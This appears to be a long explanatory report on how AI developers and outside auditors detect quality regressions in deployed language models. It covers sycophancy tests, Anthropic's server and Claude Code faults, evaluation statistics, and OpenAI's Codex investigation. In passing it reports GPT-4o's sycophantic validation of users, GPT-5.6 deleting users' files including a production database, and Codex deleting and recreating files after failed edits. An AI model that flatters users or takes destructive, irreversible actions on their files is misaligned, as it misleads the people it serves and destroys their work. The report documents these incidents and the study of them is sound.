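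Expert review is slow and expensive, and experts often disagree with users. In *Substance over Style* (2025), users and three experts rated the same 155 coaching conversations. Their agreement was low to moderate, and was highest on fairly objective aspects of goal setting. A language model agreed with each group less than the groups agreed with each other. Expert review therefore cannot replace users' ratings, but experts can judge things that users cannot, such as whether medical advice is sound.

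### Tests that can stop a release

A company can set limits on known faults in advance and refuse to release a version that exceeds them, however much users like it. Some tests of sycophancy don't require an answer key. Naveed and Fain used 1,591 pairs of stories that described one conflict from opposite sides. The baseline model told both sides that they were not at fault in 25% of the pairs, and the strongly sycophantic persona did so in 63%. In another test, the model gives feedback on the same piece of work with and without being told that the user really likes it.

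One such test is not enough because sycophancy takes several forms. Both sycophantic personas validated users in 94% of answers, but the stronger one was much more likely to endorse both sides of a conflict. Han and colleagues recommend using predicted hearts to screen new versions only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety.

In its second post, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said that it would:

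- add sycophancy tests to its release process;
- give expert testing more weight;
- sometimes let volunteers try a version before release;
- announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The post does not say how much sycophancy would block a launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether a later version met the standard.

OpenAI made a less validating model, GPT-5, the default in August 2025. Some users found it cold. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that October that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The faulty update had also done well on return visits, so a company with such a goal needs behavioural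 tests that can block an update even when its return visits are good.

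## Faults in Claude that evaluations missed

Users in OpenAI's live test liked a faulty version of GPT-4o, but Claude's users twice complained of real declines in answer quality when Anthropic's own evaluations showed little or nothing wrong. Three bugs in the systems that run the models caused the decline in August and September 2025, and three changes to Claude Code caused the one in March and April 2026. Anthropic published a detailed account of each episode.

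### Three bugs in the servers

Anthropic offers Claude directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and runs it on three kinds of chip: Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. Each kind needs its own software, so a bug can make answers worse on one kind but not the others. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (17 September 2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in late August.

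| Fault | Models and dates |
|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August until a fix that began on 4 September |
| Corrupted output on TPUs | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler fault on TPUs | Haiku 3.5, late August to 4 September; probably Opus 3, until 12 September; possibly Sonnet 4 |

The routing bug, the first to appear, sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for a coming version of the model that could read a million tokens at once. Those servers gave worse answers, though Anthropic did not explain why. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

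A bug that affects a small share of requests can still reach many people. About 30% of the Claude Code users who were active in this period had at least one message go to a wrong server. If each conversation had an independent 0.8% chance of hitting the bug, a user with 44 conversations would have a 30% chance of hitting it at least once. Routing was also "sticky": once a wrong server had answered a message, it usually answered the follow-ups too, so some users got a whole conversation of worse answers while others got none.

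The corrupted output came from a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers on 25 August. The setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A Thai greeting could appear in the middle of an answer to an English question, or an obvious syntax error in a program.

The compiler fault affected the choice of the next token. The software usually keeps only the most likely tokens, enough to make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability, and draws one at random. To find them, it has to rank tokens whose probabilities are spread over many chips. Anthropic used a fast approximate ranking that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the TPU, sometimes made the ranking completely wrong, and the most likely token was lost. For example, if the next word should be "is"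 with a probability of 90%, "was" with 6% and "has" with 4%, software that loses "is" will write "was" 60% of the time and "has" 40%.

An earlier workaround had hidden this bug. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most likely token was sometimes dropped at a temperature of zero. The model computed probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler carried out some steps in 32 bits for speed, so two steps could rank different tokens highest. Anthropic added a workaround. In late August 2025, it fixed the mismatch itself and removed the workaround, which exposed the fault in the approximate ranking.

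The fault was hard to reproduce. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but removed the new code there as a precaution. It then switched to an exact ranking, which was slightly less efficient.

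### Why finding the bugs took weeks

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the routing bug began.

The fault took longer to detect partly because it affected few requests. Anthropic published no figure for the harm, so this example assumes that the wrong servers raised the failure rate from 5% to 25%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the average failure rate would rise by only 0.16 percentage points, and a test would need about 300,000 responses per arm to detect the rise. In the worst hour, the average would have risen by 3.2 points, and about 1,000 responses per arm would have been enough.

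Anthropic first releases changes to small "canary" groups to get early warning of problems. In a canary group of 10,000 responses, about 80 would have come from the wrong server, and 16 of those would have failed because of it. But about 500 responses would have failed anyway, and that number typically varies by about 22 by chance, which is more than the 16 extra failures.

An analyst could easily see the same loss by comparing the two kinds of server instead. Detecting a gap between 5% and 25% takes only about 50 responses from each, and just over 6,000 requests would have included 50 misrouted ones. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because, with sticky routing, many of the 50 would come from the same few conversations. The analyst would also need a log of which server answered each request, and a reason to look at it. A benchmark run on separate servers cannot reveal a routing bug,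 however many questions it has.

Claude also often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a stray Thai word appears halfway through a calculation, Claude may still reach the right answer, and a benchmark that grades only the final answer would mark it correct. Suppose the corruption affected one answer in 200 and Claude recovered nine times out of ten. Accuracy would fall by 0.05 percentage points. Even at the 1.3% flip rate that Kübler and colleagues saw between identical runs, a paired test would need more than 300,000 questions to detect the loss.

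Counting answers that contain characters from the wrong alphabet would be far more sensitive. A healthy system should produce almost none, and if one answer in 200 is corrupted, a sample of 600 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. They limit when engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. A program could count stray characters without anyone reading the text, but only once engineers knew to look for them.

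The symptoms also differed by platform. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the two TPU bugs affected neither service. People using the same model through different services therefore gave contradictory reports. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. By 9 September, Anthropic had listed only two bugs in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). It said detailed user reports had helped isolate them.

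Besides better evaluations, unit tests can help catch such bugs. A unit test runs one small piece of code and compares the result with a known answer. Mike Hearn, in a Hacker News comment quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, pointed to an apparent absence of these tests. An engineer could run the approximate ranking on thousands of random lists of probabilities, at many batch sizes, and check that it always keeps the most likely token. Each result is either right or wrong, so a single failure would prove that there is a bug. However, the test would have had to include the settings that triggered the fault, and this fault could disappear when the surrounding code changed.

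### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code combines a model with a harness, the software that sends the system prompt, runs the commands the model generates, and controls how much of the conversation the model receives at each step. In spring 2026 the faults were in the harness and its settings. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces complaints about quality to three changes.

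| Change | Introduced | Undone or fixed | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 occasionally thought for so long that Claude Code seemed frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. Its evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks at medium, and Anthropic had judged the loss acceptable. A notice in the program explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. After 34 days, Anthropic reversed the decision, which it now calls "the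 wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic has not published the size of the loss. Longer thinking probably helps most with hard problems, so an average over many easy problems could have understated the loss for people with hard problems.

The deletion bug began as an attempt to save computation. The harness normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation, so that Claude can later see why it made each edit. The service also caches a processed copy of the conversation, which reduces the computation needed for the next message, but clears it after a period of inactivity. When someone returns after an hour, the service has to process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a comment in which Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained that, with 900,000 tokens, this can use up a significant part of a user's allowance.

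Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug made the harness delete it again at every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning from the current turn. Claude kept working but became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd tool choices. The repeated deletions also made the cache useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their limits sooner than expected.

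The bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One involved message queues and ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

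The length limits were meant for Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy. A new instruction told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final answer, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks, saw no loss on the evaluations it ran, and released it with the new model.

### Removing prompt lines one at a time

During the investigation, Anthropic removed individual lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations after each removal, a method called ablation. On one evaluation, the length limits caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limits in its release of 20 April.

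Testing a prompt with individual lines removed (ablation) can expose a harmful line that a comparison of whole prompts would miss. If one new line raises a score by 2 points and another lowers it by 3, the new prompt scores only 1 point lower than the old one. Removing only the harmful line raises the score by the full 3 points, which is easier to detect and shows which line to change.

The method can still miss lines that duplicate each other. Suppose a prompt contains two instructions to be brief, and either is enough to make Claude leave out a useful explanation. Removing one changes nothing, because the other still has its effect. An engineer could remove lines in pairs, but a prompt of 40 lines has 780 pairs. Starting from the old prompt and adding each new line separately takes fewer tests and would expose both instructions, but it misses harm that arises only when several new lines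 act together. Anthropic reports that the length limits did their harm in combination with other prompt changes, so it had reason to test them within the full prompt.

### Whether the 3% drop could be chance

Anthropic has not disclosed which evaluation showed the drop, how many tasks it contained, how often it was repeated, or whether 3% means percentage points. Scores on similar evaluations vary by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

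Tiny differences early in a task can decide the outcome. In one example, two runs of the same model at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They then ran different commands, and only the second solved the problem.

If each run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard error of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points. A drop of 3 points is 1.4 standard errors, and chance would produce a drop at least that large in 8% of comparisons. The more lines and evaluations a company tries, the more likely it is to find such a drop. The table assumes one run per version and independent errors. It uses up to 20 lines and ten evaluations as an illustration.

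| Comparisons made | Chance of a 3-point drop somewhere, one model | Chance of a 3-point drop in both models at once |
|---|---|---|
| One line, one evaluation | 8% | 0.6% |
| One line, ten evaluations | 56% | 6% |
| 20 lines, ten evaluations | over 99% | 71% |

The agreement between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 is good evidence if Anthropic suspected the length limits from the start, but weak evidence if they were only the worst of 20 lines. Anthropic may also have used more tasks or repeated runs, which would make the result much stronger. A real loss is plausible either way, because Anthropic had already noted that being wordy makes Opus 4.7 better at hard problems.

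An engineer could settle the question by repeating only the evaluation that showed the drop, with and without the suspected line. Because this is a single test, it needs no correction for the other combinations of line and evaluation. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, four new runs per version give an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 3 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference of 2 points takes nine runs and a difference of 1 point takes 36. By the same formula, a difference of 0.1 points would take about 3,500 runs per version, or nearly 1.8 million attempts at a task.

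New runs would also give a fairer estimate of the loss, because the largest of many noisy differences usually exaggerates the true one. But repeating the same tasks cannot show whether the loss extends to others. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which one set-up led another by 5.4 points on a family of tasks, and a single task contributed a 30-point advantage. An engineer should therefore check the results task by task and repeat the comparison on a different set of problems.

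Both versions of the model must also run on equally powerful machines. In Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, the computing resources available to the model changed its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark, by up to 6 points. Terminal-Bench's developers followed Anthropic's method to reset the limits on time, processors and memory for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which produces fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0.

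Removing one instruction has little downside, so even a moderate chance that the instruction did harm was enough reason for Anthropic to remove it. Concluding that it lowered the quality of users' programs by 3% would take much more evidence.

### Blind spots and remedies

The two episodes reveal five weaknesses in Anthropic's testing. The table matches each with the closest remedy that Anthropic announced.

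| Blind spot | What it hid | Announced remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Losses that build up over a long session | More sensitive evaluations, and a broader set of them |
| Clean sessions | The deletion bug, which required an hour's pause | Automated code review that can read more of the related code |
| Staff using a different build | Faults in the version that customers had | More staff on the exact public build |
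| Averages over platforms | Bugs confined to some servers or chips | Continuous evaluation on the live systems |
| Too few evaluations | The harm from the length limits | A broad set of evaluations for each model and every change to Claude Code's system prompt, with continued ablations |

Longer tasks can magnify a small loss. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the result. The model completes 36.6% of such tasks. If the chance of a mistake rises to 1.1% per step, it completes 33.1%, so a loss of 0.1 points per step becomes 3.5 points per task. Detecting this loss takes about 2,900 long tasks per version instead of 166,000 separate steps. The long tasks need more computation, but there are far fewer results to grade. They can also reveal faults that never occur in short tasks, such as forgetting. The drop will be smaller than 3.5 points if the model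 notices and corrects its mistakes.

Running more tasks in fresh sessions would never have triggered the deletion bug. Research benchmarks often share this weakness. For example, both harnesses that Bjarnason and colleagues used keep the entire conversation. A targeted test would have needed only to start a session, move the clock forward by more than an hour, send three messages, and check that Claude's new reasoning was still there after the third.

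Anthropic's remedy relies on code review instead. When Anthropic gave its review tool the faulty code and all the related repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about, and the company did not report how many false alarms the tool raises on sound code.

Other harnesses have similar gaps in their testing. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of the harness Qwen Code with the same model. Every specific case of lost quality it documented had passed all the project's automated checks. Changes to context management, which decides what the model sees of the conversation, were among those most often associated with losses, which fits Anthropic's experience.

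They also found no significant improvement in the share of problems solved over the 35 releases, though later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. The token increase is the firmer result because each release attempted only 50 problems. If 15% of the results flipped between two releases, a single run could reliably detect only losses of about 14 percentage points or more.

Having staff use the public build removes one difference between them and customers, but it would not have been enough to expose the deletion bug, because the display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Continuous evaluation on live systems can detect routing bugs, but in early August 2025 only about four of 500 test questions would have gone to a wrong server. Those four would barely change the average score, so the analyst must also split the results by server, chip and platform.

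Running more evaluations covers more kinds of harm but also produces more false alarms, as the table of chance drops shows. A company that runs ten evaluations on every prompt change therefore needs a rule for repeating any that show a loss, or engineers will learn to ignore those results.

### Gradual rollout and soak periods

Anthropic also promised gradual rollouts and soak periods for changes that "could trade off against intelligence". In a gradual rollout, a company gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. A soak period is a deliberate wait at one stage before moving to the next.

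Waiting improves precision. Suppose a service has a million sessions a day, 5% of which fail, and 1% of users get the new version. After one day, there are 10,000 sessions on the new version to compare with the much larger group on the old one, and the minimum detectable effect is about 0.6 percentage points. After a week it is about 0.23 points, if the sessions are independent and the company can tell which failed. Waiting also helps catch faults that take time to appear. The deletion bug could not affect anyone until a session had been idle for an hour.

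A rollout works best as a live A/B test. If several changes roll out at once, each needs its own random assignment so that an analyst can separate their effects. Otherwise, overlapping changes cause confusion, as they did at Anthropic in spring 2026. The lower effort setting began on 4 March and the deletion bug on 26 March. Between 4 March and 20 April, only the days from 10 to 16 April were free of all three faults.

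These precautions work only if someone recognises that a change might affect quality. The effort setting and the length limits clearly could. But the deletion of old reasoning looked like a way to save computation, and the load-balancing change of 29 August 2025 looked like routine maintenance. A rule covering only obviously risky changes might have missed both. Kübler and colleagues' advice to test any change to the serving software, even one that should make no difference, would have covered both.

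### Evidence on whether the remedies worked

The second episode partly tested the remedies that Anthropic had announced after the first. In its April report, Anthropic writes that it could immediately confirm that the API and the servers that run the models were unaffected. In August 2025, it had needed weeks to find faults there. This suggests that monitoring of the servers had improved, although Anthropic did not explain how it ruled out server faults. The improvement did not extend to Claude Code's harness, where neither internal use nor evaluations at first reproduced the problems users described.

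Anthropic fixed the deletion bug after 15 days and released its first fix for the routing bug after 30. The comparison doesn't show much, because the deletion bug had distinctive symptoms, while the routing bug at first affected fewer than one request in 100.

Evidence on the remedies of April 2026 is less direct. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full and shipped the fixes, but fixing three known faults does not show that the new checks will catch the next one. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user still found instructions to be brief in the system prompt after the announced reversal. The user wrote a script to counteract five supposed failures, some of them unrelated to length, and saw better results. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the support is weak because the script changed several things at once and the user ran no controlled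 comparison. The remaining instructions may also have been different from those Anthropic removed.

Anthropic could test the new checks by planting faults. One team would add faults to some test builds, such as misrouting 1% of requests or dropping old reasoning after a pause, and another team would run the checks without knowing which builds were faulty. If the checks caught 18 of 20 faults, the detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% interval from 68% to 99%. Including builds without faults would also let the teams measure the rate of false alarms. The measured detection rate would probably be somewhat too high, because engineers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

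## Checking from outside whether a model has changed

Anthropic traced the faults in Claude by searching its own code, logs and settings, but users and independent auditors can only send requests and study the answers. That is enough to detect very small changes in a model, often for less than a dollar. Showing that a change has made the answers worse takes far more requests.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

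In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. They gave each version 50 easy programming problems and submitted the answers, exactly as written, to a website that runs and checks code. The share that passed fell from 52% to 10%, and many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique, objected that the June version's code failed to run only because the model had added text around it. Once Chen and colleagues removed such text, the June version passed 70% of the problems and the March version still passed 52%. With 50 problems, that gain could be luck, but the model's ability had not collapsed. But the instructions had asked for code only, so the new format would still break any software that ran the answers automatically.

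The critique also objected to a test that asked whether numbers were prime. At first every number in the test was prime, so the March version, which tended to guess "prime", scored higher than the June version, which tended to guess "composite". In a revised test, half of the 1,000 numbers were composite, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. But Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, and about 95% of composites in that range have a factor below 30, which makes them easier to recognise. The critique used only composites without factors below 30, and found all the versions equally poor.

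### Model equality testing

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but many people pay a host, a company that runs the model on its own servers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a way to check whether a host serves the original model:

1. The auditor chooses some prompts, such as 25 Wikipedia passages to continue.
2. The auditor collects about ten answers per prompt from the original weights and ten from the host, both at temperature 1.
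3. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token.

The test statistic is

D = W₁ + W₂ − 2B

W₁ is the average number of matches between two answers from the original, W₂ the average between two from the host, and B the average between one answer from each. If both sets come from the same distribution, all pairs match equally often on average and D averages zero.

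Suppose the answer is a single word. The original writes "big" 70% of the time and "large" 30%, while the host's version writes each 50% of the time. Then W₁ is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, W₂ is 0.50 and B is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50, so D is 0.08. The auditor then shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates D each time to learn how large it can become by chance. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a D at least as large as the real one.

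In simulations with five models, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as 4-bit or 8-bit quantization and the KGW watermark, using ten answers per prompt. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic.

The test compares answers position by position, so it can miss a change in how words combine. Suppose the original model answers "Paris, France" half the time and "Rome, Italy" the other half. If a faulty version answered "Paris, Italy" and "Rome, France" equally often, each word would still appear at the same position just as often, so D would average zero even though every answer was wrong.

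In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each serving one Llama model at one host. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed significantly from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of the original model. They flagged eleven: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

A pass does not prove that a host runs unaltered weights. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed on every model although it had disclosed using quantization. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) gives the same caution about resellers of unofficial access to closed models. An auditor has no weights to run for closed models and must use the developer's own service as the reference. At one reseller, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers that differed significantly from OpenAI's.

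### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

To catch a change when it happens, an auditor has to repeat the test, perhaps every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the cost by using the token probabilities that some services return with an answer. They send only the letter "x", request one token, and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. They repeat this several times, average the values for each token, and compare the averages with earlier ones. An ordinary answer shows only which token was selected, but the probabilities also show how likely the other top tokens were.

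At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks with this method would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing. The method could even detect a single step of additional training. However, it needs the model's output probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned them.

They monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked some of the hosts about early cases, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

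A newer method needs only the visible text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, rounding errors make the model's choice between them vary from run to run. Even a slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

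Each check runs five such prompts three times. If a tie is intact and both tokens are equally likely, the three runs of a prompt agree by chance a quarter of the time, but this happens on all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks. Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to one with 14 billion.

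### Differences between honest hosts

Hosts also choose their own sampling settings and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. These choices affect the answers, so an auditor who compares every host with one reference set-up will accuse some honest hosts of changing the model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for differences in settings. It scores each answer by how surprising it is under the claimed model, then finds the temperature at which the whole batch looks most typical. Different settings tend to shift all the scores together, and adjusting the temperature corrects for most of that shift. If the host has sent some requests to a cheaper model, those answers still look unusual after the adjustment, and the auditor counts them.

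With 200 requests, the test's false alarm rate was at most 7% at each of 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest. When a host sent one request in ten to another model, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 set-ups. An adapted version of model equality testing had no power to detect this once the researchers calibrated it to tolerate the same honest settings. But their own test also failed completely in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. It is not a test for quantization, because it accepts 8-bit versions as honest. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that whether an auditor can detect a 4-bit version depends on the prompts and the model.

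### Why a change is not necessarily a loss

All of these tests detect differences between models, but they don't measure quality. Together AI's customers received a larger and newer model than the one they had requested. It probably gave most of them better answers, but the test still correctly flagged the difference.

A distribution-preserving watermark could also cause a model to fail model equality testing, even if individual answers are no worse on average. Shared seeds make answers to the same prompt more alike, which increases W₂.

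D is only a rough guide to the size of a loss. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found that D explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two versions. They measured only the size of the gap, not which version was better, so a large D does not show whether a host has lost or gained accuracy.

People sometimes disagree about what counts as a loss of quality. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion-poll questions in March 2023 but 22.1% in June, when it often replied that it had no personal opinions. A researcher who uses the model to simulate survey respondents would call that a loss, while someone worried about political influence might welcome it. James Zou, who co-wrote the study that reported these figures, says in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say in general whether the models are getting better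 or worse.

An auditor can therefore run a cheap distribution test first and, if it detects a change, run a paired test on graded tasks. For the paired test, the auditor needs either saved answers from the old version or access to that version. Access is easy to keep with open weights, but often impossible with a closed model that the company has replaced.

### Developers who check their hosts

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, directly tests the quality of its models when other companies host them. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes an early tool that focused on tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to run other software. The tool sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service, according to SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI*.

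The company later released a broader set of tests with its model Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many reports of odd benchmark scores turned out to involve wrong sampling settings. Subtler differences remained, and Moonshot found they were widespread when it tested various hosts. The full set of tests takes about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight GPUs each.

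One test uses the 2025 AIME problems, because cache faults and quantization losses that don't show up in short answers can be detected in long solutions. The model attempts each of the 30 problems 32 times, and Moonshot's own service scores 98.4%. All 960 attempts count toward the sample size, because the test only compares how well hosts do on these same problems. By the rule from the first section, the minimum detectable effect is about 2 points.

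Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it benefits when other hosts look bad. But the code for most of its tests is public, so a host that disputes a result can run those tests.

### Fifty coding tasks a day

Outsiders can't compare the weights of closed models such as Claude, so they track the models' scores over time. Marginlab, which has no affiliation with the major AI developers, runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. Anthropic's September 2025 report on its server bugs prompted the project, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*.

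The table shows what such a tracker can detect if the model normally solves half the tasks, results are independent, and the normal rate is known precisely from a long record of past results.

| Period | Tasks | Smallest observed drop that is significant (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 13.9 | 20 |
| One week | 350 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 1,500 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

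If the baseline is measured only over an earlier period of the same length, the minimum detectable effect rises to 28 points for a day and 5.1 points for a month. Even with a perfectly known baseline, detecting a loss of 0.1 points would take more than a century.

*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists similar thresholds for Marginlab's tracker: 13.8 points for 50 tasks, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. A measured drop must reach the threshold to count as statistically significant, so the tracker would miss a true drop of exactly that size about half the time.

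Repeating the same 50 tasks every day would make the tracker more sensitive, because task difficulty would no longer vary. Scores in Bjarnason and colleagues' runs of 500 coding tasks had a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, which corresponds to about 4.7 points for 50 tasks. The minimum detectable effect would then be about 13 points in a day and 2.4 in a month, but the result would apply only to those 50 tasks.

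In January 2026, the Hacker News user qwesr123 pointed out in the discussion *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that Marginlab's tracker showed a significant drop of about 4% over a month. If that means 4 percentage points, the drop is 3.1 standard errors when measured against a precisely known baseline, but only 2.2 when measured against a single earlier month. The first would be strong evidence of a decline and the second modest evidence, especially since a tracker that updates every day has many chances to raise a false alarm. Neither would show whether the cause was the model, the servers or Claude Code itself.

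Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* plots daily results with 90% confidence intervals. Even if nothing changes, these intervals will miss the true rate on about one day in ten, or nine or ten times in 95 days, so a reader looking for bad days will probably find some.

Both trackers take their tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. When OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks, its automated review flagged 27% as broken, and its human reviewers flagged 34%. If a third of a tracker's tasks failed regardless of what the model wrote, a drop of 6 points on the other tasks would lower the overall score by only 4 points. Marginlab uses a selected subset, which may contain fewer broken tasks.

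### What complaints are worth

Users try a model on far more tasks than any tracker does, but they also complain about releases that haven't got worse. Willison (2023) suspected that people who thought GPT-4 was declining were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. Complaints also mix different problems. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, several users report that the program hangs, one asks whether there is an outage, and another objects to OpenAI's rules on content.

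Yet users noticed the GPT-4o fault and both declines in Claude before the companies had explained them. In July 2026, users also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files, including one developer's production database. OpenAI then confirmed that this could happen, though rarely, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*.

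These cases make complaints look more reliable than they are. A company that finds a fault may publish a report, but when complaints don't lead to a fault, it usually has nothing to publish.

A complaint is weak evidence of a fault if users often make it about sound releases too. Suppose one release in ten has a serious fault, and users complain in general terms after 95% of faulty releases and 80% of sound ones. Such complaints raise the probability of a fault only from 10% to 12%. But if several users report the same specific symptom, such as Korean text in an English answer, after half of faulty releases and 2% of sound ones, those reports raise the probability from 10% to 74%. Specific reports also help engineers find the fault.

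### OpenAI's investigation of Codex

OpenAI's programming tool Codex received more and more complaints after the model GPT-5-Codex launched on 15 September 2025. The Codex team saw no problem in its own use of the tool or in its main product metrics, but OpenAI assigned engineers to investigate full-time. It published the results on 31 October in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025).

The engineers first improved the feedback command so that they could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it, and were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. They moved all staff to the same set-up as customers and removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off. A dedicated group then spent a week proposing possible causes and testing them one by one.

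| What OpenAI checked | What it found | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Types of hardware | Slightly worse results on some older machines, which it removed | Not published |
| Compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary | Worse results with each compaction in a session, and more sessions using it | Not published |
| Software that constrains the choice of tokens | A bug that made answers switch language mid-sentence | Under 0.25% of sessions |
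| File editing | The model sometimes deleted and recreated a file after a failed edit | Rare |
| Slow tasks | The model retried some tasks with ever longer time limits | A few examples |
| Encoding of requests | Two extra line breaks | No effect on performance |
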